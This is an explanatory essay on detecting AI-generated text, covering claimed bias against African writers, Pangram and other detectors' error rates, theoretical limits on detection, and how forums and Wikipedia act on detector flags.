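The second claim could be true even if the detector wrongly flagged Black and white authors' stories at the same rate, say one in 1,000. If suspicious readers checked 5,000 stories by Black authors and 500 by white authors, they would wrongly accuse about five Black authors and probably no white ones. Emily Bender makes the related argument that such software gives racism a veneer of objectivity.

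A detector's low error rate doesn't show whether people check some groups' writing more than others'. That would take a record of whose work was checked, including checks that found nothing, and it would have to cover more than prizes. *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (Chakrabarty, 2026) recalls that suspicion in 2026 also reached commercial fiction such as *Shy Girl*, a novel that Hachette cancelled. A 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley gives some support to the worry about unequal suspicion. In the US, twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones said that somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts and doesn't separate a teacher's suspicion from a detector's error.

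The best case for the first claim comes from the opinion piece in the Pan African Review, which argues that schools in former British colonies taught generations of students a formal, correct and carefully structured English. An American editor may find "kindly" or a long, balanced sentence unnatural, but a Nigerian graduate learned to use both at school. The piece defends Jerry Falade, a Nigerian novelist who also denies using AI. His agents withdrew his book after an offer of more than $2 million.

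Olang' (2025), in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, writes that a client returned a proposal he had worked on for days and asked for "a more human touch". He concedes that his prose resembles a chatbot's in its balanced sentences and transitional phrases. The client was judging by how the text read, so this is good evidence that people mistake human prose for a chatbot's, but it doesn't show that Pangram does.

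The blogger Cremieux answered the schooling argument with a test on the *Pan African Review*. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024, but many from 2025 and 2026. If African writers' schooling caused the flags, Pangram should also have flagged some of the older articles, because that schooling didn't change in 2024. According to Whitcomb, Pangram's chief executive told Cremieux that the company hadn't trained the classifier on the journal. If that is right, memorised articles don't explain the result.

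Whitcomb adds that Pangram labels the opinion piece 100% AI-generated. This doesn't strengthen the reply, because a detector with the alleged bias would also flag the piece.

The 150 articles are strong evidence against a large bias on that journal's prose, but the false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. They are also journalism, whereas the Caine story is fiction and first appeared in a different magazine, *The Shallow Tales Review*. Neither side has a large test on short stories by African writers. African literary magazines could provide unpublished submissions from before ChatGPT for such a test, if the authors agreed. It would show whether Pangram's low average error rate holds for this kind of writing, but not who wrote "The Blue Fighter".

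### One passage, three results

Pangram labelled an essay by Freddie deBoer 100% human but labelled one section of it 100% AI, both with high confidence, so it must have made a mistake, whoever wrote the text. In July 2026 a reader had accused deBoer of using AI in the year-old essay and pointed to that section of about 300 words. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human. He says he uses no AI for anything he publishes.

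A detector that combines weak evidence can flag a section of an essay without flagging any third of that section or the whole essay. Suppose it flags a text when the evidence for a machine author reaches 100 to 1, and each third of the section gives 5 to 1. No third is flagged, but together they give 125 to 1, so the section is. If the rest of the essay favors a human author by 1,000 to 1, the evidence for the whole essay is 8 to 1 in favor of a human.

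Surrounding text can also change the label a classifier gives to the passage itself. In Pangram 4, which appeared ten days after deBoer's post, the labels of neighbouring paragraphs influence a section's own label. If the version deBoer used worked similarly, the surrounding text could have changed the section's label from AI to human.

This helps explain why the labels changed, but not why the reported confidence was high. A detector should report low confidence when a passage is too short to judge, but deBoer never saw a low-confidence notice. He also warns that many people read "100% AI" as certainty, when the percentage is the share of the text that Pangram attributes to a model.

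How the reader chose the section also matters. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 sections of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of such sections and its errors are independent, someone who tests all 17 sections of an entirely human-written essay has an 8% chance of getting at least one flag. A moderator who receives a screenshot of one flagged paragraph should therefore run the detector on the whole post and ask what else the accuser tested.

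deBoer reports that he could also get a label of 100% human by placing AI-generated text inside human writing. A member who writes most of a long post and pastes in one generated paragraph may also go undetected.

### Short posts and rewritten text

Whitcomb notes that Pangram's technical report gives a false negative rate of around 1.5% for texts of 50 to 99 words, over four times its overall rate. The false positive rate at that length is about 0.02%, five times the overall rate.

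In Jabarian and Imas's tests on passages under 50 words written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPTZero missed 13% of the Amazon reviews and 14% of the blog excerpts, while Pangram missed 1.5% and 3.4%. Each rate is based on only about 60 passages, so one more miss would have raised it by more than a percentage point.

Jabarian and Imas also ran their machine passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows how many of GPT-4.1's passages each detector missed before and after rewriting.

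| Detector | Amazon reviews, before | Amazon reviews, after | Blog posts, before | Blog posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0% | 2.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.5% | 68% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 51% | 57% | 7% | 16% |

Pangram and GPTZero were almost equally good on the original passages, so a test without rewritten text would have missed the main difference between them. The results come from one service in 2025, and both services and detectors have changed since.

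Pangram's reported accuracy drops to about 65% on mixed text, such as a chatbot's answer that a person has partly rewritten. When a model polishes a person's draft, what counts as an error depends on the site's rule. Pangram's flags on human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited would be correct for a site that bans AI editing, but false positives for a site that objects only to machine-written posts.

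A forum member might write a post about tomato blight in German and ask ChatGPT to translate it into English. The English wording is machine-written throughout, although every observation is the member's own. An accurate detector should flag the post, so a forum that wants to keep such members needs a rule for translations. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) call detecting machine translations an important and underexplored task, but they left it out of their own tests.

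### Wikipedia's editing tasks

In most tests, a model writes a complete text on some topic. Quaremba and colleagues instead chose three tasks in which Wikipedia's editors see a use for language models. In the first, a model wrote the opening paragraph of a section from facts it had retrieved from the web. In the second, it summarised an article as an introduction. In the third, it removed biased wording from an existing sentence or paragraph with as few changes as possible. The human texts for the first two tasks came from article versions that predate ChatGPT.

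Four models performed these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the detectors on English texts. mDeBERTa is a multilingual classifier that Quaremba and colleagues trained for the test, while GECScore and Binoculars need no training. Humans wrote half of the texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | mDeBERTa | GECScore | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
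| Write a section's opening paragraph | 87% | 77% | 59% |
| Summarise an article | 89% | 75% | 61% |
| Remove bias from a paragraph | 77% | 72% | 56% |
| Remove bias from a sentence | 61% | 63% | 52% |

Even 87% is too low for automatic decisions. If it meant a 13% error rate on both human and machine text, and 5% of new paragraphs were machine-written, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The figures are for smaller detectors and older chatbots, from 2024 and early 2025. Quaremba and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero.

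Realistic instructions make machine text harder to detect. When a model received only the titles of the article and section, its English paragraphs scored 0.02 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences two texts share. When it also received questions about the content and retrieved facts, they scored 0.25. Tests with bare instructions therefore make detection look easier than it would be for text that a careful editor produces with a model.

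Binoculars may also have been hampered because language models are trained on Wikipedia, which may make its human-written articles unusually predictable to them, as famous documents are. That would narrow the gap between human and machine text that Binoculars depends on. Binoculars did better in Vietnamese, averaging 67% on opening paragraphs, which would fit this explanation if its scoring models were trained on less Vietnamese text.

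The detectors that scored near chance on single sentences had to distinguish a person's small correction from a model's, in sentences that people had mostly written. When human editors removed bias from an English sentence, they deleted 14% of its words on average and added 7%, and the models learned from examples to make similarly small changes. If "machine-written" means that a model produced most of the wording, many of the sentences in the machine group don't qualify. The low scores show that a site can't enforce a ban on all AI editing by checking single sentences, but they are much weaker evidence about whether detectors can find posts that a chatbot wrote entirely.

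### Typical errors of each method

The table lists the typical errors of the four kinds of detector. How often each occurs depends on the tool and its threshold.

| Detector | Human text it may flag | Machine text it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover markers | Jokes and quotations; discussions of chatbot codes; a member's own post with a link from ChatGPT | Nearly all of it, including any answer that the member copied without a code or cleaned up |
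| Word lists | Promotional or formal prose; posts by members who have always used the listed words | Short posts without a listed word; text from newer models; text whose typical words somebody has replaced |
| Probability-based detectors | Standard notices; famous or much-reprinted texts; plain prose by language learners | Answers to unusual requests, for detectors that use perplexity alone; small edits to human sentences; text from models that favor less predictable words |
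| Trained classifiers | Very short reviews; kinds of writing missing from the training data; a passage cut out of a longer text | Short posts; generated paragraphs inside human writing; text from new models before retraining; for some classifiers, "humanized" text |

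## Does detection get worse as models write better?

Suppose 10% of the human posts on the gardening forum end with a one-sentence summary, while 60% of an older chatbot's posts do. A rule that flags such summaries works fairly well until members switch to a new chatbot, which ends only 10% of its posts that way. The new chatbot may write more like a human in every respect, in which case no rule can separate the two as well as before. Or it may have replaced the summary with another habit, such as opening 60% of its posts with a remark about the soil, when only 10% of human posts open that way. A rule that flags those remarks would then work as well as the old rule once did.

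Detection can get worse because machine text has become more like human text, or because it has changed in other ways. Moderators see the same drop in both cases, but writing a new rule or retraining a classifier on new examples reverses it only in the second. If the text has become more like human text, part of the loss is permanent.

### A limit that no detector can pass

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculated how much a detector loses when the two kinds of text come closer. They measure closeness with the total variation distance, or TV. If *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities that the human and machine sources produce the text *x*, then

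TV = ½ Σ |*P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. It is also the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that a single rule flags. The old summary rule flagged 60% of machine posts and 10% of human ones, so TV was at least 0.5.

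This gives a limit on the catch rate, the share of machine texts that a detector flags:

catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The limit on AUROC follows from a picture. Plot the catch rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, with both running from 0 to 1. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve can't rise above the line where the catch rate equals the false positive rate plus TV, so a triangle in the top left corner of the square is out of reach. Its two short sides each have length 1 − TV, and its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Therefore

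AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.3, the triangle has an area of 0.245 and AUROC can't exceed 0.755. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595. The table also shows what these distances mean for a forum that accepts a 1% false positive rate and has 5% machine-written posts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
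| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 73% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 83% |

The last row is an example from Sadasivan and colleagues. A detector can catch 90% of machine text with 1% false positives only if the TV between human and machine text is at least 0.89, which means the two overlap by no more than 11%.

The best possible detector often falls short of the AUROC limit, which is 0.595 when TV is 0.1. It would reach that limit if 10% of machine posts contained a code that people never type, 10% of human posts contained a misspelling that no chatbot makes, and every other post were equally likely to come from either source. Without the misspelling, TV would still be 0.1, but the best AUROC would be only 0.55.

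### Judging many posts together

A moderator who suspects an account can usually read more than one of its posts. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that having more posts to read makes detection possible whenever the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is above zero. Their main example is a Twitter account that belongs to either a bot or a person.

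Their proof relies on counting how often a habit appears across many posts. Suppose it appears in 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts, and the two kinds of text are otherwise identical, so TV is 0.1. In 1,000 posts, the habit would appear about 450 times for a human account and 550 times for a machine account. A threshold of 500 separates them almost perfectly, because chance typically shifts either count by only about 16. With ten posts, the expected counts are 4.5 and 5.5, and chance can easily hide the difference.

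For *n* independent posts by one author, the distance between the two sources is

TV<sub>n</sub> ≥ 1 − e<sup>−*n*·TV²/2</sup>

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, with a 2 in front of the exponential. The version here follows from an inequality in *Cutoffs for product chains* (2017), by which the distance for *n* posts is at least 1 − (1 − TV²)<sup>*n*/2</sup>. If TV is 0.3 for a single post, the distance for 100 posts is at least 0.989. If TV is 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 900 posts. A new model that halves TV quadruples the number of posts a moderator needs for the same guarantee.

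The formula gives the minimum number of posts, and the actual number depends on how the texts differ. If 10% of machine posts contain a code that people never type, 22 posts are enough to catch 90% of machine accounts with no false positives. TV is also 0.1 for a habit that appears in 45% of one group's posts and 55% of the other's, but catching 90% of machine accounts then takes about 320 posts, with 1% false positives. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) uses this kind of pair as a hard case. With *k* posts, the distance rises to at most TV × √(2*k*), so four posts would raise it to at most 0.28.

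More sentences can help in the same way as more posts. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave existing detectors longer passages of news and Wikipedia text, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Rewording the machine text lowered AUROC by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. They also gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would have raised it to only about 0.81. Passages that appeared in both training and test pairs might explain the rest of the increase.

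### When more posts add little

A bot that posts the same advert 50 times gives a detector hardly more evidence than one advert would. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection about the sentences in a document, because they are often related to one another. They add that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on one assignment, and that a person may edit or write some of a bot's posts.

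Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to posts that fall into groups, such as several posts on one topic, where ρ measures how strongly the posts in a group depend on each other. Detection requires more posts as ρ or the group size increases. But their proof covers only weak dependence. If an account's posts form one large group and TV is 0.1, the proof holds only for ρ below about 0.05.

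A person's style causes a worse problem. Each human account reflects one person's settled habits, so its posts aren't a random sample of all human posts. Suppose a habit appears in 45% of human posts overall but in 60% of one member's posts. A single post would be very weak evidence against her, but over 320 posts she would show the habit about 192 times, well above the threshold of about 165 that gives 1% false positives among average accounts. The detector would almost certainly flag her, and further posts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

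Averaging a classifier's scores across an account's posts can make detection much more accurate. Trokhymovych and colleagues scored posts from the fox8 bots, Twitter accounts exposed in 2023 by the phrase "as an AI language model" in their posts. One of their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.720 on single posts. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised it to 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves and the posts were independent, 20 posts should have given about 0.995, and about ten would have been enough for 0.97.

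Schnell considers the two theoretical results compatible, since the limit concerns the distance between two sources and the reply concerns how much evidence a detector has. He adds that neither source is fixed. A lawyer and a schoolchild write differently, and a model's output depends on its version and instructions. To detect machine text reliably, a forum would need a large distance between every kind of member and every chatbot in use, which a large average distance doesn't guarantee.

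### Detectors that failed on old bots

Detectors can also fail on text that isn't especially well written, such as the posts from the fox8 accounts. In their June 2026 study, Trokhymovych and colleagues tested two classifiers that other researchers had trained on social media text. OSM-Det had an AUROC of 0.999 on the collection it was trained on, but 0.620 on the fox8 posts. The other classifier, trained on a collection called MultiSocial, scored 0.974 on that collection and 0.582 on the fox8 posts.

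Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute these losses to how the training collections were made. Much of the machine text in them came from models that reworded or extended human text. A bot that writes a new post from an instruction may leave different traces. Better writing can't explain the losses, because the bots date from 2023 and other researchers published both collections in 2025.

Mislabeled posts may account for some of the loss. Yang and Menczer identified bot accounts rather than individual machine-written posts, so some of the posts may not have come from ChatGPT. If only half came from ChatGPT, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.75 on single posts. But the three transformer classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained scored 0.71 to 0.72 on the same posts, so better training can recover some of the loss.

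The training data came from two models, Gemma (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (235 billion), which imitated real Reddit and Telegram users in the threads where those users had posted. The table shows how well four detectors recognised the imitations.

| Detector | Posts by Gemma | Posts by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.727 | 0.607 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.737 | 0.629 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.812 | 0.596 |
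| Classifier trained on the imitations | 0.978 | 0.961 |

The new classifier lost only 0.017, so a suitable detector could still find most of the difference between Qwen's posts and human writing. The first three detectors alone would have made the larger model seem much closer to human writing. The small loss that remains could mean that Qwen is slightly closer to the users it imitated, but the two models come from different companies, so size may not be the reason.

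A forum can run the same comparison when a new chatbot appears. If retraining the classifier on the new chatbot's text restores the old accuracy, the text had changed without becoming more like human writing. If it doesn't, the text may have become more like human writing, or the retrained classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

### Classifiers that learned their datasets

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) examined which features classifiers use. They trained four kinds of simple classifier on 30 measurable features, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs. One set of training texts, PAN, contains essays, news and fiction. The other, COLING, is more varied and includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers.

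The scores here are F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of machine texts caught into one number from 0 to 100. An XGBoost classifier trained on PAN scored 96.94 on other PAN texts and 67.23 on COLING. The other three classifiers fell from 95 or more to between 75 and 77.

Even 77 is a very poor score, because about 63% of the COLING test texts were machine-written and a detector that flagged every text would score the same. The best classifier trained on COLING itself scored only 80.25 and, according to its error counts, flagged 74% of the human texts. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may help classifiers cope with other collections, because those trained on it scored 78 to 83 on PAN. But flagging every text would score about 78 on PAN if its test set had the same mix of human and machine texts as its validation set.

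The COLING classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged typically had one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly identified typically had 17. Such a classifier would flag most short forum posts, whoever wrote them. It has learned how texts are laid out in one collection, so it can fail on a new collection even if chatbots haven't changed.

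Pudasaini and colleagues then tested the best classifier from each collection on text from three newer models.

| Model | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The COLING classifier had the most trouble with Gemini 3 Pro, which the PAN classifier almost always caught. This suggests that the two classifiers depend on different writing habits. If GPT-5.2 had simply come closer to human writing than the other models, both classifiers should have had the most trouble with it. The COLING column looks better than it should, because that classifier readily flags human writing and the test included no human texts.

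On a third collection, the best of the four PAN classifiers had an average F1 of 64, while combining all four raised it to 95. The classifiers had no new training data, so the 30 features must already have been enough to tell human text from machine text.

### Are chatbots converging on human writing?

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text, and support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens, and the larger ones came closer to the true probabilities. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Nobody can calculate TV over all possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared short sequences of groups. The distance fell as the model got larger.

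These experiments show that a larger model imitates its training text better when it is trained only to imitate. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots, which have been through post-training. Sorting the vocabulary into five groups also hides most differences in word choice.

The limit on the catch rate gives a more direct test, because it implies that TV is at least the catch rate minus the false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages and missed at most two of 297 machine passages. TV between the human and machine passages was therefore around 0.99 or higher, which puts the AUROC limit at almost 1.

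Frequent ChatGPT users can also detect AI-generated text accurately, as Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. These users couldn't do so if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated text were small.

A detector's failure doesn't set an upper limit on how far apart human and machine text are. Opace's detector missed most short machine passages, but a better one might have caught far more. It is therefore much easier to prove that the two kinds of text are far apart than to prove that they are close.

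Counts of particular habits also show no steady convergence with human writing. Druck, writing for Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra talks 12 times as often as people do about what things aren't, even though it uses the well-known chatbot words less than people do. Astra also uses far fewer em dashes than people do, so it hasn't converged on the human rate there either. Claude's score for mannered prose has risen 19% since Claude Opus 4, and Gemini uses intensifiers, such as "very", 13 times as often as people do.

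The formatting differences in *SurfacePrint* also tended to be larger for newer models. Franzen's report that Claude Opus 5.5 sounds more human is some evidence that model and human writing are converging, although the model still overuses thousands of patterns. The number of overused patterns can't be converted into a total variation distance, because the patterns overlap and many are rare in any one post.

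People could also begin to write more like models. TechRadar reported in September 2026 on a study by a researcher named Mıhcı, who describes AI wording gradually becoming ordinary human vocabulary. This would lead detectors to flag more human writing by mistake. It would also make retraining less effective, because a detector trained on newer texts may accept AI-influenced writing as normal and miss more machine text. However, such wording can go out of fashion quickly. In the study, "delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024, but only 0.12% of those from 2026, for which the data were incomplete.

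### Why better writing can stay recognisable

A raw language model learns to predict human text, so a perfect one would have a total variation distance (TV) of 0 from the text it learned from. Post-training instead makes highly rated answers more likely, and people may give high ratings to answers that few people would write.

In the standard mathematical description, this training changes the probability of each answer *x* to

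*p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>raw</sub>(*x*) · e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup>

where *r* is the rating and β controls how far the model may move from its raw version. Suppose 30% of human answers to gardening questions end with a short list of next steps, and a raw model does the same. If raters prefer such answers by 3β, training multiplies their odds by about 20. The share rises from 30% to about 90%, so this habit alone creates a TV of about 0.6. Each answer may well be more useful than before, yet the model has become easier to recognise because it does the useful thing nearly every time.

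Chakraborty and colleagues make a similar point about people with moderate English skills. A model that helps them may write better than they do, and a detector can use that difference. On a gardening forum, where members make typing errors and wander off the subject, a chatbot's prose could improve without becoming more like a typical member's.

People also change their style more than chatbots do. Reinhart explains in an interview with Johndrow, in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, that people adapt their writing to the situation and may be formal in one place and informal in another. Post-training encourages a manner that pleases many raters across many tasks, so a chatbot may write a joke and a complaint in the same helpful tone.

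A company could instead reward its models for imitating people. OpenAI has already tuned its models to leave out em dashes on request. If a company trained a model to match the whole range of forum posts, the total variation distance (TV) between its text and human posts could fall, and the limit that TV places on detection would begin to matter.

Asking a model to sound human may not work. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, had a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrite machine texts to sound more human. After three rounds, a RoBERTa classifier still flagged 95% of them. The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs had risen from 0.77 to 0.92, moving further from the 0.57 found in human texts.

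The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The rewritten texts averaged 18 verbs and the human texts 62, and shorter texts naturally repeat fewer verbs. The classifier also flagged 76% of formal human texts as machine-written, so flagging 95% of the rewritten texts is much less impressive. Mistral-7B is old and small, so a leading model might follow the same instruction better.

### Detectors and the models of 2026

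*SlopShape* (2026) provides stronger evidence on current models. It describes a detector that uses only the structure of commercial web posts, not their wording. On posts by five leading models, its average F1 across the human and machine groups was 98.0. The figure was 98.1 after each model had reworded its own posts, so a model can replace its typical words and still leave a recognisable structure. The result may not carry over to forum comments, since a three-sentence comment has very little structure.

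Updated classifiers also do well on complete texts that recent models write in their usual style, as in Pangram's case study on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before Pangram retrained its classifier for version 3.3, the classifier had been labeling some text from new chatbots as human. A change in style would explain why detection gets worse when a model comes out and recovers after an update. If the new models had come much closer to human writing, retraining would have helped less.

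Detectors that nobody retrains can make machine text seem harder to detect than it is. Fast-DetectGPT did worse on several of the newest models in the *SurfacePrint* test. A site that used only this detector could easily conclude that machine text was becoming more like human writing, even though the same texts could still be identified by their formatting.

Missed texts can also distort estimates of how much text is machine-written. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) used Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and found that the share of mainly AI-generated articles had levelled off. If all three detectors missed more text from newer models, the measured share could level off while the real share kept rising. Agreement between the three detectors makes this less likely, but they could share a weakness.

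Current detectors have more trouble when a model imitates a particular person, as they did in Epoch AI's test. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured a smaller effect on social media posts. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.986 when the model received only a description of the user, and 0.953 when it also received the user's earlier conversations. The classifier had trained on both kinds of imitation, so outdated training examples don't explain the difference. Very short posts were even harder to classify, with an AUROC of 0.920 on posts under 50 characters, compared with 0.990 on those over 150.

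## What can a website safely do with a flag?

In the first forum example, the classifier flags 570 of 10,000 posts, and people wrote 95 of them. If a flag only moves a post to the front of a moderator's queue, a moderator spends a few minutes on each of those 95 mistakes and the member never hears about it. If each flag leads to a ban, the forum loses up to 95 innocent members.

### How sure a site has to be

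Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a machine-written post and *h* the harm of doing the same to a human one. If *p* is the probability that a machine wrote the post, acting does more good than harm when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

The table applies this to five actions. The harms are invented, and each site would have to choose its own.

| Action | Harm if wrong, for each unit of benefit if right | Lowest probability that justifies it |
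|---|---|---|
| Move the post up a review queue | 0.1 | 9% |
| Label the post | 2 | 67% |
| Hide the post behind a click | 5 | 83% |
| Delete the post | 20 | 95% |
| Ban the member | 200 | 99.5% |

The classifier's precision at its original threshold, 83%, seems just enough for hiding posts, but it is an average over all the flags. At the higher threshold in the same example, the classifier flags 400 posts correctly and 9.5 wrongly. Lowering the threshold to the original one adds 75 correct flags and 85.5 wrong ones, so a post that scores between the two thresholds has only a 47% chance of being machine-written. The forum could hide posts that score above the higher threshold and send those in between to a moderator.

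If a website bans members only after several flags, the number it wrongly bans depends on how the wrong flags are spread among members. In the earlier forum of 1,000 members with 500 wrong flags a year, banning anyone who gets three flags in a year would wrongly remove about 14 people if the errors were random, or 20 if they all fell on the same 20 members.

### Two forums that use a classifier

Under its policy of 3 July 2026, the EA Forum uses a post's Pangram score to label it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or to leave it unlabelled. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine text get no label. An author who disagrees with a label can write to the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

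Authors can also see the label before they publish, because saving a draft runs Pangram automatically. This lets a wrongly labelled author complain before anyone else sees the label. It also lets someone reword a generated post until the label disappears.

LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI, automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The rule used to apply only to new users, but in 2026 LessWrong extended it to established ones and announced that it would lower the threshold. Authors may still publish machine text inside a marked block that names the model. Text that a model has only lightly edited needs no block, and authors can ask the moderators for an exemption before publishing more heavily edited text.

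One established author objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts, because he dictates his drafts, has a model clean them up and then edits the result. A moderator replied that all four posts he had linked scored 0.0 on the forum's detector and were fine. The detector's results conflicted with the written rule, and the moderators relied on the detector and their own impression of the posts.

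A post wrongly labelled on the EA Forum stays readable, but one wrongly rejected on LessWrong is kept from readers until a moderator steps in. Lowering the threshold can only add to those wrong rejections. Neither policy gives an error rate measured on the forum's own posts. Publishers are adopting classifiers too. *Substack is adding an AI detection feature* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July that the newsletter platform had partnered with Pangram.

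### Wiki Education's use of Pangram

A site can also treat a flag as a reason to check something other than authorship. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes this in the most detail. The organisation runs courses in which students and others write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In 2025, its staff ran Pangram on all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), all created after ChatGPT's release.

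About half the staff then spent a month checking the 178 articles. Only 7% had invented sources, fewer than the staff expected. More than two-thirds had a sentence that failed verification, meaning it cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. A program that only checked whether the cited sources exist would have passed most of these articles. Most of the text that staff later removed had looked acceptable at first.

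The staff moved some of the articles back to sandboxes, which are practice pages outside the encyclopedia. They cut others down to a few lines and proposed the worst for deletion, although other Wikipedia editors objected to several of those proposals.

The check doesn't show how much machine text Pangram missed, because the staff examined only flagged articles. Checking a random sample of the 2,900 unflagged articles would have given a rough estimate.

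Such a sample would also have shown how often unflagged articles fail verification. People misreport sources too, so a failed check doesn't prove that a model wrote the article, and the "more than two-thirds" figure doesn't measure Pangram's precision. The best evidence that its flags were right is that it flagged no articles from before ChatGPT. Researchers working with Wiki Education later used Pangram to check student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release, and it labelled all of them human.

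### Alerts while students are still writing

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education used Pangram to check participants' edits in near real time. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, 314 (22%) of them for live articles. Most of the rest came from sandboxes, where students were doing early exercises such as choosing an article or outlining their changes.

Some of the sandbox alerts were wrong. Pangram made mistakes on bibliographies, which mix sentences with formatted citations, and on outlines made of headings and fragments. The staff turned off the alert emails for those two exercises. They also changed their software to extract the prose from each edit and convert it to plain text before sending it to Pangram. A forum could do the same with lists of plant names.

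In a handful of other cases, Pangram correctly flagged a section as machine-written, but the student had copied it from an existing article to improve it, so it would have been wrong to accuse the student of generating it.

An alert triggered an automatic email, and the staff removed flagged text from live articles. The text could go back if the course's instructor could find each fact in the cited source. Many students swore they had written their text themselves, but under this rule nobody had to settle who wrote it. A student whom Pangram had wrongly flagged could recover the text by showing that it was accurate.

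Only 5% of the 6,357 new editors that autumn had an alert on a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25% from the earlier trend and credits its emails and training for the difference. But the 25% was a projection, and there was no comparison group without the emails. Some students may also have lowered the count by rewording chatbot text until Pangram stopped flagging it.

### Wikipedia's own rules

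Wiki Education's staff could remove text because they ran the courses and had time to check it. Wikipedia's volunteers follow rules that give a detector much less weight.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors accepted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that model-related reports were overwhelming editors. The ban has two exceptions. One lets editors use a model to improve their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the wording as "basic copyedits", but a later copy of the rule has "refinements", which sounds slightly broader.

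The other exception is translation from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation, anyone who saves a raw machine translation as a draft must immediately tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that stylistic signs alone can't justify sanctions against an editor, because some people naturally write like a model. It advises looking at the editor's recent edits and at whether the text follows Wikipedia's main content policies, including the requirement that sources support an article's claims. Wiki Education's checks are much the same.

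Under a rule from August 2025, Wikipedia administrators can delete a whole article without the usual discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that editors need a quick way to delete bogus content because it is equally quick to generate. The rule requires unambiguous signs of machine-written text. Slashdot lists pasted chatbot remarks such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations of papers that don't exist, and irrelevant sources, such as beetle research in an article about computer science.

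According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a high detector score never justifies fast deletion. Pangram's measured error rates may well be lower than those of some signs that can justify it. Irrelevant references, for example, can have other causes, and a faulty editing tool once inserted irrelevant medical references into many articles. But both an administrator and the article's author can read a pasted chatbot remark or look up a cited paper, whereas they can't inspect the reasons for a score of 98%. The score may also change with the next version of the detector.

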